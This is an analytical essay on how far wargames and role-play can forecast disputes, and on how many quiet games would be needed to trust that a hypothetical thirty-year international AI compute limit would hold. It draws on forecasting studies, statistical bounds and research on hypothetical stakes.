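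The Telco Takeover is the best parallel for rival firms. In 2001 the managers of CenturyTel, a regional telephone company, offered to sell their mobile business to the larger Alltel. Alltel declined, then bid 40 per cent above the share price for the whole company. CenturyTel's board resisted, and Alltel appealed directly to the outside shareholders. Alltel eventually bought only the mobile business, much as CenturyTel had first proposed. Four of the ten role-playing groups predicted this, and none of the seven game theorists did. With four possible answers, ten random guesses would include at least four correct ones more than a fifth of the time, so this dispute is weak evidence that role-play can forecast what rival firms will do.

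In all eight disputes, the parties disagreed openly and were about to settle or escalate. None involved a party secretly breaking an agreement it had signed. The results are therefore more relevant to an open dispute under the compute limit, such as a state refusing inspectors entry to a military site, than to whether that state would build a hidden data centre.

The researchers have been less cautious. In Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online journal, Armstrong says he has worked on forecasting since 1960 and has never seen another method bring such large improvements. In Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, the two researchers hope that political and military leaders are using role-play and structured analogies to decide how to respond to Libya. The evidence for using these methods in decisions about war is one dispute between states,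 which ended without a war.

### How far to trust the 62 per cent

The players chose from a list of possible outcomes. For six of the eight disputes, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute had ended, so they knew which outcome to include. When Green asked five people to compare the lists with what had happened, most thought that in three disputes no option matched the outcome completely. Someone running a wargame about the compute limit would have to list the possible breaches before any happened, and might leave out the one that matters.

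The descriptions also came from people who could know the outcome. Green based his description of the takeover partly on an article published after the deal. For the Personal Grievance dispute, he interviewed the three main people involved and let them comment on drafts. This made the descriptions accurate, but small choices of emphasis could have pointed players towards what happened. Players also started with a well-informed description of the parties and their aims, whereas the writer of a scenario set in the 2040s has to invent the governments' aims.

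Armstrong suggested that researchers may choose disputes with surprising endings because those are more interesting, which would make guessing methods look worse than they are. He checked this by comparing disputes that guessers found easy with those they found hard, and role-play removed about half of the errors in both groups. But the same selection could have affected all of these disputes.

In the table, students scored 11 per cent on average, well below random choice, on the three disputes that Armstrong had chosen for his research in the 1980s (the artists, the football players and the appliance maker). The students must have actively expected other outcomes, which suggests that these disputes did end surprisingly. Role-players led the students by about 44 percentage points on those three and by about 23 on the other five. The smaller lead is probably the better guide to an ordinary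 dispute.

The two researchers also had an interest in the result. Armstrong had collected the role-play data for four of the six original disputes, and he acknowledged that the people running the experiments expected role-play to do well. He feared that reviewers would reject Green's 2002 paper because it challenged accepted beliefs, so, with the editor's permission, he told Green that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept it as long as Green responded reasonably to reviewers' serious concerns. He then published a favourable assessment of the paper. Armstrong argues, however, that the design favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the students were in a class at the time.

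The comparison with game theorists shows less than it seems to. Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so he tested their guesses rather than the theory's own predictions. The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarises a comment by George Wright citing a review of 20 studies of expert judgement, in which experts performed well in six and poorly in nine. Doing better than experts is therefore a low bar in fields where they rarely find out whether they were right, which probably include one-off disputes. The post also reports an objection from another commentator, Bolton, that designing a good role-play already requires game theory.

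Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied to the commentators that it would be valuable for advocates of game theory to repeat the study. His later work with Armstrong is not an independent check, since the same two researchers designed it. Language models could now easily act out the disputes thousands of times, but accounts of the Euphrates crisis or the Alltel bid may be in their training data. Green discarded the answers of students who identified the real dispute. It is harder to tell whether a model is drawing on such accounts, so a convincing repetition would need disputes that ended after the model's training.

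### From one decision to thirty years

Even if 62 per cent is right, it is the chance of correctly forecasting one decision in a dispute already under way. The parties in these disputes took days or months to decide. What happens to the compute limit depends on a long series of decisions, many by people not yet in office.

Imagine that the limit's history turns on five disputes, and that a role-play forecasts each one correctly with a probability of 0.62, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all five right is

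0.62⁵ ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent.

Guessing at random, with a 28 per cent chance of being right on each dispute, would get all five right about once in 580 attempts, so role-play is far better than guessing but would still usually get at least one wrong. If the organisers could run each dispute many times and match Green's seven out of eight, the chance of getting all five right would rise to about 51 per cent. That calculation is generous because it assumes that the players have a correct description of each new dispute. In a single game that covers thirty years, if the players get the second dispute wrong, they start the third from a situation that will never occur.

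### Famous hits and misses

Practitioners usually defend wargames with examples instead of measurements. Green opens his 2002 study with an example from the late 1990s, when the New Zealand government was splitting up its electricity generator. The executives of Contact Energy, a private rival, played the managers of the competing companies to see how they would trade. The results conflicted so strongly with the executives' beliefs about the market that the company ignored them. A Contact manager later told Green that the role-play had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

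The US Navy's games between the world wars are the best-known success. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that officers at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. This is good evidence that the games prepared people, as Perla and McGrady argue, but much weaker evidence that they forecast the war. If officers play a war in very many ways, some of the games are bound to resemble the real one, and an admiral in 1941 could not have known which.

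Perla and McGrady list FEMA's July 2004 exercise as a failure, but it could also count as a correct forecast. In its scenario, a fictional hurricane flooded New Orleans, and Katrina did so thirteen months later. Either way, the exercise provides little evidence about forecasting human decisions, because the organisers chose the hurricane and it didn't depend on anything the players decided.

Armstrong's Vietnam example comes second-hand from a history by the journalist David Halberstam, and appears to concern one of the Pentagon's SIGMA games. Senior officers acted out a bombing campaign against North Vietnam and concluded that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing at all would be better than either. President Johnson chose limited bombing, and it failed, as the officers had concluded it would. Nobody can check their other two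 conclusions, because the United States did not try either course in the same circumstances.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, students at the US Marine Corps University played a game about such an invasion. The game took the attack as given, so it could test expectations about how the fighting would go but not about whether Russia would attack, which is the question most like whether a state would break the compute limit. Members of the university's staff published an account of the game a few days after the real invasion began, so readers learned of it only after events had made it interesting.

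Failures are harder to find, because people seldom write about a game that led nowhere. One writer for the USNI Blog, an opinion site of the US Naval Institute, cites Iraq as an example. He calls it one of the most wargamed conflicts from 1990 to 2003, but says the games ignored much of what followed the invasion, including the insurgency. He gives no count of the games or their results.

### Why the successes give no hit rate

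A hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true. Stories about successful games can't establish it, because they cover only some of the forecasts that came true and almost none of the rest. The same kind of evidence is missing for role-play in law. Lawyers widely use it to prepare for trials, but Armstrong searched the literature and found no study of how accurate it was.

Stories about wargames can mislead if people retell the successes more often than the failures. If 20 out of 200 games resembled what later happened, and people retold half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, there would be stories of ten successes and nine failures. Anyone judging from those stories would think that wargames are right 53 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

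It is also hard to decide what counts as a success. A long game contains dozens of moves, and someone who knows how events turned out can pick the two or three that fit. A game can also look like a false alarm because it worked. If a team playing a firm moves its engineers abroad, and the drafters of the compute limit respond by closing that gap, no real firm will make the move.

Washington and Lee University in Virginia has a record that avoids most of these problems. Beginning in 1908, its students held mock political conventions to choose a presidential candidate for the party out of office, usually two or three months before the real convention. Armstrong reports that they named the right candidate 13 times out of 18 up to 1984. Each convention named one person in advance, so anyone can count the misses. For the 12 conventions with an opinion poll from about the same time, the students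 were right eight times. The simpler method of picking the leader in the poll was also right eight times.

Armstrong attributes this to the number of parties. Two sides in a negotiation are easy to reproduce, but it is hard to match all the states, interest groups and politicians at a convention. He expects role-play to have its greatest advantage when two parties interact. The compute limit has five main parties and many minor ones.

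## What can a set of games prove about whether a future would hold?

Green and Armstrong's role-players had to find the one decision that the parties would reach. The claim that the compute limit would hold for thirty years is different, because it says that nobody would defect in that time. If organisers run the compute game many times, a single defection can refute this claim, but it can't be proved by any number of games in which nobody defects.

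### What one defection shows

A single game can disprove the claim that a future would be stable if players find a tempting way around the limit that would also work outside the game. If they find none, other players still might, such as a former customs officer who knows how smugglers relabel shipments of chips.

The defection has to be reasoned, because players also break agreements for reasons unrelated to the agreement. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how some players ignored the nuclear game's goals. A few tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible. Others provoked their opponents for fun or used nuclear weapons at random. If a team playing a firm cheats on the last turn, it may be doing so only because the game is about to end.

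Some players do what they think the organisers want. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and Marine Corps, says in its guide to military field experiments that analysts who ask participants about a puzzling action are likely to hear, "We thought you wanted us to do that." So before counting a defection in the compute game, the organisers need to read the team's notes and ask whether its reasons would also lead a real firm to defect.

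### How high the chance of defection could still be

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. We would expect a short run without a disaster from a safe operation, but also from a moderately dangerous one.

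We can work out how dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that a game ends in a defection. If *p* is the same in every game and the games are independent, the chance that *n* games in a row are all quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a long run of quiet games surprising. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce the run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left, called the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which

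(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so that *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials. When *n* is large, the result is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 cases, because it overstates the risk in smaller series.

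| Quiet games in a row | Upper bound on the chance of defection per game | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 43 | 7% | 7% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

Two series of games about advanced AI show how many games organisers can realistically run. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of an exercise in which players act as senior US officials during a robot insurgency. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Neither series tested a compute limit, and the 43 games were far from quiet.

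Even if nobody defected in four runs of the compute game, the true chance of a defection in any one run could be a little over one half. If the chance were exactly one half, four runs in a row would pass without a defection about 6 per cent of the time.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to decide how many cases they need. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients also took a protective treatment and all kept their hearing, doctors could say with 90 per cent confidence that the rate of hearing loss was below 31 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one compute game in ten ends in a defection, organisers would need 29 games with no defections.

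The bound applies only to players. If players cheated only a quarter as often as governments would, 43 games with no recorded breach would still be consistent with a chance of about 27 per cent that governments would cheat. The count also depends on the umpire noticing every breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm whenever a study reports none. In the compute game, a firm's team might split one training run into several that each fall under the limit, and the umpire might record the turn as compliant.

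### From a three-year game to a thirty-year agreement

The same guide recommends asking how long the researchers followed their patients. Similarly, a game that covers three years of the compute limit tests only a tenth of its duration.

Suppose the chance of a defection, *p*, is the same in every three-year stretch. The chance that the limit lasts thirty years, or ten stretches, is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰. After ten quiet games, the bound on *p* is the value for which this chance equals 0.05. Ten quiet games are therefore compatible with a chance as low as 5 per cent that the limit lasts thirty years. The figure is this low because ten games of three years add up to only thirty years of play, so the organisers have in effect watched the agreement survive once.

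For *n* quiet games, the lowest chance of lasting that the results do not exclude is

0.05^(10/*n*).

Forty-three quiet games would support a 50 per cent chance that the agreement holds, and 100 would support a 74 per cent chance. Supporting a 90 per cent chance would take about 285 quiet games. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising were played between September 2020 and July 2024. At that pace, 285 games would take about 25 years, nearly as long as the agreement they were meant to test.

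Fewer games would be needed if each covered more years. If each game covered all thirty years, 29 quiet games would support a 90 per cent chance that the future would hold for that long. But a game that covered thirty years in one day would need turns of several years, which would leave out much of what happens within each turn.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is probably wrong. Chips may become easier to hide, and the leaders who signed the agreement will leave office. Suppose the chance of a defection were 1 per cent in each of the first five stretches and 20 per cent in each of the last five. The limit would have about a 31 per cent chance of lasting. But there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a hundred games set in the opening three years all passed without a defection, and the formula would then give the limit at least a 74 per cent chance. The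 calculation could also underestimate the limit's chance of lasting, if the parties came to trust each other and the risk fell.

Organisers can avoid assuming that the risk is constant by spreading the games evenly over the agreement's life. If they set one game in each of the ten stretches, the chance that all ten are quiet is the product of the ten chances of survival, which equals the chance that the limit lasts. The same bound then holds even if the risk changes over time. Setting games that far ahead is difficult because someone has to write the scenario for year 28, including who governs each state and what AI systems can do by then.

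The organisers should also calculate a single bound for the whole agreement. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when people combine several probabilities. Suppose the organisers run ten games in each of ten stretches and all 100 are quiet. If they bound each stretch separately, each has at least a 74 per cent chance of survival, and multiplying the ten figures gives 5 per cent. But that assumes the worst case in all ten stretches at once, which would make 100 quiet games almost impossible. A single calculation from the same games gives the whole agreement at least a 74 per cent chance of survival.

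### Why repeated games are not independent

All these figures depend on the games being independent of one another. Repeated games usually share a scenario, organisers and a pool of players, and any of these can make their results similar.

*Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020) analysed 44 games of the board version of SIGNAL, all played at four events between December 2018 and April 2019. People at the same event may hear the same explanation of the rules, come from the same university or military unit, and talk about the game during breaks, so their games may turn out alike. If every table at an event behaved identically, the 44 games would provide no more evidence than four.

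Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such clusters. If each event has *m* games, and ρ measures how alike the games at an event are (0 for no more alike than games at different events, 1 for identical), then *n* games are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In this case *m* is 11. With an invented ρ of 0.2, the 44 games would be worth about 15, and if all had been quiet the bound would be about 18 per cent instead of 7. With ρ equal to 1 it would be 53 per cent.

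Exercises about advanced AI have the same weakness. Girven counts 52 runs of RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence, but these used only nine scenarios. If a scenario hides a tempting path from the players, it will do so in every run of that scenario. Intelligence Rising kept largely the same design over its 43 games, and its published findings come from the recollections of three lead facilitators. After watching the same game for years, they may notice a pattern once and then look for it. They also say that later participants knew more about the risks of AI than earlier ones.

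Participants almost certainly learn from one run to the next. Fresh players would help, but CNA says that organisers of field experiments can rarely find them, and that new groups may differ from the old ones. Organisers of most such experiments struggle to reach five runs, and planners tend to add variations once they hear that an event will be repeated.

In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) object to such changes because analysts cannot compare games that differ in several ways at once. They are right if the aim is to learn what one feature does, such as whether surprise inspections reduce cheating. But variation helps when testing whether the compute limit would hold. Twenty runs of one scenario test that scenario thoroughly, but twenty different scenarios are more likely to include one in which a government in trouble decides to cheat. If the limit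 held in all twenty, the bound would apply to the average risk across them, which is closer to what the people drafting the agreement need to know. Organisers who want both can run a few identical games within each of several different scenarios.

Organisers can also distort the count by restarting a game that goes wrong early. Under CNA's guide, they may restart when an early defeat would waste the event, but their report must treat the first result as no less valid than the second. In the compute game, a firm might break the limit within the first hour and leave the other teams with little to do. If half of all games went this way, and the organisers restarted each one once and reported only the last result, three-quarters of the reported games would be quiet.

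Researchers can run a game many times by putting it online. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Experiences with SIGNAL*, explain that experiments need many samples, especially when the effect is small, which pushes researchers towards online games. The online version of SIGNAL took about an hour, compared with four for the board game, and produced 447 of the 479 games that Letchford and colleagues analysed. Thousands of people played, but too few were online at once, so team members logged in to make up the three players each game needed. About two-thirds of players were paid. An hour-long online compute game could reach 285 runs, but it would have to reduce secret data centres and inspections to a few fixed options.

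### How much a quiet game should change our minds

The bound treats every quiet game as equally good evidence, but a game is informative only if its result would probably have been different had the future been unstable. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the future is stable by its probability if the future is unstable. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of stability after the game are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

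The following numbers are invented. Suppose we think the compute limit is equally likely to be stable or unstable. Suppose also that a game would be quiet, with no defections, 95 per cent of the time in a stable world, where a few players defect by mistake or for fun, and 50 per cent of the time in an unstable one. The likelihood ratio of a quiet game is 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, so one quiet game raises our confidence in stability from 50 to about 66 per cent. A defection would be ten times as likely in the unstable world as in the stable one (0.5 against 0.05).

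Now suppose that players are more reluctant to cheat than real governments, and that games are quiet 98 per cent of the time in the stable world and 85 per cent in the unstable one. Because these players rarely cheat in either world, a quiet game is only about 1.15 times as likely in the stable world as in the unstable one, and it raises our confidence in stability to only 54 per cent. A defection is still strong evidence of instability, because it is 7.5 times as likely in the unstable world (15 per cent against 2 per cent).

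The bias could also run the other way. Players might expect a betrayal, because stories of this kind usually contain one, and defect to move the story along. Suppose they defect in 60 per cent of games in the stable world and 80 per cent in the unstable one. A defection is then only weak evidence of instability, but a game without one is twice as likely in the stable world.

| Players | Quiet if stable | Quiet if unstable | Confidence in stability after one quiet game | Odds for instability from one defection |
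|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 95% | 50% | 66% | 10 to 1 |
| Reluctant to cheat | 98% | 85% | 54% | 7.5 to 1 |
| Eager to cheat | 40% | 20% | 67% | 1.3 to 1 |

If the games are independent, we can multiply the ratios. Ten quiet games with eager players would favour stability by about 1,000 to 1, while ten with reluctant players would favour it by only about 4 to 1. We therefore learn little from the number of quiet games in a report until we know how eager the players were.

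Running more games with the same scenario adds only limited evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the players' briefing makes the inspectors look so good that no team would consider cheating, however tempting it would be in reality. Then, even in an unstable world, there is at least a 20 per cent chance that no team will cheat in any game using this briefing, whether the organisers run ten games or ten thousand. The likelihood ratio in favour of stability can never exceed 1 / 0.2, or 5 to 1, so if we start at 50 per cent confidence, we can never pass 83 per cent. Only a different briefing, or evidence about how good real inspectors are, could raise our confidence further.

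### Results that run against a bias

The invented figures suggest that, in any set of games, the most informative results are those that go against the players' known bias. A bias makes one result common whether or not the future is stable, so we learn little from seeing it. Players are more likely to act against their bias if something in the depicted future pushes them to. If players hesitate to cheat, for example, we learn more when they cheat than when they comply, and the reverse is true if they are eager to cheat.

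CNA's advice on comparing new equipment with old follows the same reasoning. Marines learn during an experiment and tend to do better in the second run, so if they use the new equipment second, any improvement may be due to practice. CNA therefore recommends testing the new equipment first, so that practice helps the old equipment. If the Marines still do better with the new equipment, its advocates have a strong case.

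Organisers of the compute game could use the same method. Suppose they expect surprise inspections to reduce cheating, and expect teams to get better at cheating with practice. They should run the game with announced inspections first and with surprise inspections second. If teams cheat less the second time despite their practice, that is better evidence that surprise inspections reduce cheating than the same result would be if the order were reversed.

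Defections unrelated to the agreement weaken the rule. Suppose that, in the game with reluctant players, a further 5 per cent of games end in a defection because someone is confused or bored, whether the world is stable or unstable. The chance of a defection rises to 7 per cent in the stable world and 20 per cent in the unstable one, and the evidence for instability falls from 7.5:1 to less than 3:1. Analysts can recover much of the lost strength by reading the teams' notes and setting aside the defections that nobody can explain. They should also check the reasons for compliance, since a team of eager players may have kept to the limit only because it ran out of time.

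The rule also requires us to know which way the bias runs, and several biases may act in one game. Low stakes might make a player reckless, while a reluctance to escalate makes the same player cautious, and a familiar story might suggest either a betrayal or a rescue. If we don't know which effect is strongest, we can't tell whether a quiet game or a defection is more informative, and running more games of the same kind would not tell us. We would need to compare players' behavior with that of people in similar positions who faced real consequences.

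## Do players choose differently when nothing is at stake?

In low-stakes play, players know that their choices have no real consequences. A player who orders a secret data centre in the compute game, for example, cannot go to prison or lose an election for it. This could bias the results in either direction. Players may gamble and experiment because they lose nothing by failing, which would make the compute limit look weaker than it is. They may also be more cautious and principled than they would be under real pressure, which would make the limit look stronger than it is.

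A small change to the earlier arithmetic, in which a breach has a chance *q* of discovery, a gain *G* and a loss *L*, covers both worries. Suppose a game shrinks *G* and *L* to the same small fraction, *s*. That alone would not change the choice, since cheating would still look worthwhile in exactly the same cases. But players also get something from the act of cheating itself, such as amusement or embarrassment. If we call this *b*, a player cheats when

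*s* × [(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*] + *b* > 0.

For a real government, *s* is 1 and *b* is small by comparison. In a game, *s* is close to zero, so *b* can determine the choice. Suppose a government would gain 100 units from an undetected breach, would lose 100 from a detected one, and thinks detection is 60 per cent likely. It would lose 20 units on average by cheating, so it complies. In a game that shrinks the stakes to a hundredth, the average loss is only 0.2 units, so a player who gets 1 unit of amusement from cheating will cheat. If detection is 40 per cent likely, the government expects to gain 20 units and cheats, but a player who would feel 1 unit of embarrassment about cheating complies, because the expected gain in the game is only 0.2 units.

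### What changes when the money is real

Economists call the gap between real and imaginary choices hypothetical bias. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for their performance. Most often, higher pay left the average result unchanged, though it often made answers less scattered. Pay improved results in tasks where effort helps, such as recalling a list. Occasionally it made results worse. In one experiment, participants had a formula that predicted correctly 70 per cent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66 per cent right, while those who earned ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63 per cent right.

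Payment mattered more for some choices that, like a decision to break the compute limit, have no right answer. When researchers asked people whether they would buy a juicer, some chocolates or a calculator, 31 per cent said yes, but only 9 per cent bought when they had to pay. People dividing a sum between themselves and a stranger usually kept substantially more when the money was real. In experiments with gambles, real money either made no difference or, with one exception, made people more cautious. It hardly changed average behaviour in bargaining and market trading.

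Camerer and Hogarth think that unpaid participants pursue other aims, such as seeming generous or bold, pleasing the experimenter or escaping boredom, and that money partly displaces these. In one dull task, people bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. They would win most by always betting on the more likely light, but they spread their bets between the two, though less so as the pay rises. In a wargame, a compute agreement that holds turn after turn is also dull, and a player might break it for variety.

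Many of the 74 studies compared small payments with larger ones, and the size of the payment seldom made much difference. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, counted only the 36 that compared imaginary stakes with real ones. In 26 of them, the typical result changed on at least one measure. He also cites pooled estimates that people overstate what they would pay for public goods, such as environmental protection, by 35 to 200 per cent. He reanalysed two newer experiments and found that, when the stakes were imaginary, people dividing five euros gave away about 9 percentage points more and shoppers were 18 points more likely to choose a yogurt.

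The compute game involves several of these kinds of choice. Building a secret data centre is a gamble, so unpaid players may be too ready to try it. Giving up a lead over a rival to honour an agreement resembles giving money away, so they may be too ready to do that as well. Negotiating the penalty for a breach is bargaining, where low stakes seem to matter least. The laboratory results therefore do not settle whether low stakes would make a count of defections too high or too low. That depends partly on whether a team treats the decision as a gamble or as a promise, which may be clear from its notes.

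Laboratory stakes are also tiny. Camerer and Hogarth saw little reason to expect very large payments to have large effects, but *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* cites later experiments by Holt and Laury (2002) in which choices made for imaginary or small payoffs poorly predicted choices made for larger ones. A government considering a breach has a great deal to lose, but Camerer and Hogarth could say little about losses because university committees object to experiments that take money from participants.

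Hypothetical bias cancels out of a comparison between two versions of a game only if it is the same in both. Fitzgerald shows that finding the same average behaviour with real and hypothetical stakes is no evidence of this. Suppose that real governments would cheat 40 per cent of the time under announced inspections and 30 per cent under surprise ones, while players cheat 50 and 20 per cent of the time. The average is 35 per cent for both groups, so a test of averages would find no hypothetical bias. But in the game, switching to surprise inspections would reduce cheating by 30 percentage points, three times the real reduction of 10.

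His reanalysis of the five-euro experiment suggests this can happen. Some participants found the money in their own envelope and others found it in the stranger's. Imaginary stakes shifted the effect of where the money started by about 9.5 points, as much as they shifted the average, but the estimate is imprecise enough that the true shift could be zero.

### Standing before colleagues

Players in a wargame do risk one real thing, their standing with the other people in the room. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling ran a series of crisis games for the Pentagon between September 1961 and October 1963. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), they lasted from Friday to Sunday at Camp David, and the most senior official involved was Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. A foolish move there could hurt an official's reputation after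 the game ended.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) cites figures from similar games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where 64.9 per cent of 77 participants reported an "extreme" or "intense" degree of emotional involvement.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in wargames, remarked that the crisis showed how realistic Schelling's games were. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a review of research on Cold War wargames, calls this perhaps the best illustration of the games' realism. Schelling told the story in a 1988 talk without naming McNaughton, and added that someone else had replied, "No, Schelling's games only demonstrate how unrealistic this Cuban stuff is."

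McNaughton's remark is good evidence that the games felt like a crisis to someone who had experienced both, but weaker evidence that players chose as they would have in a crisis. He may have noticed only that the arguments and uncertainty were similar. Also, the first four games were about Berlin, so he had no game decisions about Cuba to compare with the real ones.

Concern for reputation can make a player more or less willing to deceive. A chip company executive playing one of the firms in front of real regulators has good reason not to show skill at hiding data centres, whereas a student playing among friends may be admired for it. Organisers can weaken this effect by having teams send secret moves to the umpire in writing, although teammates would still know who proposed what.

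### Moral hesitation in RAND's two games

Emery mainly discusses two Cold War games built in the mid-1950s by separate divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. The mathematicians wanted a game that could predict the results of a strategy, and Olaf Helmer, one of its designers, described the player as "something like an analogue computer". Players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies, and could see one another's boards. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and the player representing the Middle East then occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war.

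RAND's social scientists found this unrealistic and built their own game. Area specialists played governments and had no fixed list of moves. Three senior diplomats joined them in the last round. Players sent their moves secretly to referees, who could leak parts of them to the other side, and a "Committee on Nature" added events such as famines and the deaths of important people. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called in print for bold policies became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

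Emery argues that realistic play engaged the players' emotions, which in turn engaged moral intuitions that the abstract game did not. The surviving records of both games contain no explicit moral arguments, so he infers the hesitation from what players did and how they described the strain. He grants that self-interest could explain the social scientists' restraint, but thinks it should then also have restrained the players in the mathematicians' game.

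That inference is doubtful because the mathematicians' rules changed which moves were in a player's interest. The rules reduced the effects of a hydrogen bomb to fixed percentage losses. In one type of attack, the target lost 30 per cent of its population if the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before. Otherwise, it lost 15 per cent. A player who cared only about the score therefore had a reason to strike first.

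The two games also differed in their players, their secrecy and their freedom of action, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. Emery says it is uncertain why the mathematicians' players were so ready to use nuclear weapons, and that they may have been testing the game's limits. Four rounds without nuclear use are also too few to rule out a high chance of it. By the formula in the previous section, the chance in any one round could still have been as high as 53 per cent.

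The contrast is still a reason to be careful about scoring. If a team loses three points for a detected breach of the compute limit, players may decide that the breach is worth three points. But realism may prompt less hesitation in the compute game than it did at RAND. The players in 1955 knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima. A forbidden training run takes place in a building full of computers that looks like any other, so players have less to recoil from.

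### What no game reproduces

Even the social scientists' game left out much of what real governments face. Its American team did not have to give domestic politics special weight. A leader living under the compute limit might face years of complaints from firms that want to build larger systems, and an opponent who promises to withdraw from the agreement. A team can read about such pressures in its briefing, but it has not lived with them. Most of them would push a state towards defection, probably more strongly in year twenty than in year one. The agreement would also gain supporters who push the other way, such as inspectors and companies whose business depends on it.

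Money matters most for the firms. The founder of a failing company may see a forbidden system as the only way to save the company, and would have little more to lose if inspectors found the system. The founder of a profitable company has a fortune to protect and would be more inclined to comply. In a game, the people playing these founders have no money at risk, so the two firms may behave more alike than they would in reality.

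Fear for their families could lead people either to keep an agreement or to break it, depending on what they are afraid of. An engineer who might go to prison would hesitate to work on a secret data centre, unless her own government ordered the work and refusing was more dangerous. A head of state who feared war would avoid openly breaking the agreement. But if he believed that a rival was close to building an AI system that could overwhelm his country, he might think that complying put his children in danger.

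Fatigue probably makes small breaches more likely than large ones. Tired inspectors skip sites, and tired officials accept a doubtful explanation to close a file. But a secret data centre takes years of planning and concealment, so a worn-out government may find it easier to keep complying. Davison found the RAND game exhausting at times, but its longest rounds lasted about a month.

The pressures a wargame leaves out seem more likely to encourage defection than to prevent it. Political resentment and commercial desperation build up over years, whereas a player can grasp the danger of discovery in an afternoon. If so, players will tend to comply more readily than real decision-makers would, like the reluctant players in the previous section.

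### Prizes, immersion and longer play

Organisers could pay players according to how well their role's interests are served, so that a firm's player earns more if the firm ends the game solvent and ahead. Even small payments should reduce thoughtless moves. Camerer and Hogarth point out that this matters especially where one unusual person can change the outcome for a whole group, as in the compute game. If each of five teams has a 5 per cent chance of defecting carelessly, about 23 per cent of games will contain a careless defection. If payment cuts each team's chance to 1 per cent, only about 5 per cent of games will.

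Prizes can also distort play. If only the winning team earns one, a team that is far behind has nothing to lose by gambling. Camerer and Hogarth warn that tournaments should in theory encourage such gambling, though researchers had not examined the effect carefully at the time. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying each team for its own results, whatever its rank.

It is harder to keep the payments from determining the result. Suppose a firm's player earns 20 dollars for complying, 50 for an undetected breach and nothing if inspectors find it. A player who wants the most money on average should cheat whenever the chance of discovery is below 60 per cent. If compliance pays 30 dollars instead, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. The number of teams that cheat would depend heavily on the organisers' guess about what a firm values. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* is about inducing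 high-stakes behaviour with small payments, but that requires knowing how people behave when the stakes are high. Researchers can measure this for lotteries, but not for governments deciding whether to break a compute limit.

Another remedy is to make the game more immersive. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), a commentary on AI and nuclear risk, reports the view that players in an immersive game behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do.

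More vivid surroundings may not be enough to make players choose as they would in reality. In the yogurt experiment, some shoppers chose in a virtual-reality supermarket, and Fitzgerald's reanalysis found no clear sign that this narrowed the gap between real and imaginary purchases. The estimate is imprecise, and buying yogurt is very different from handling a crisis. Vivid games also don't always make players cautious. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that shocked its participants, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange.

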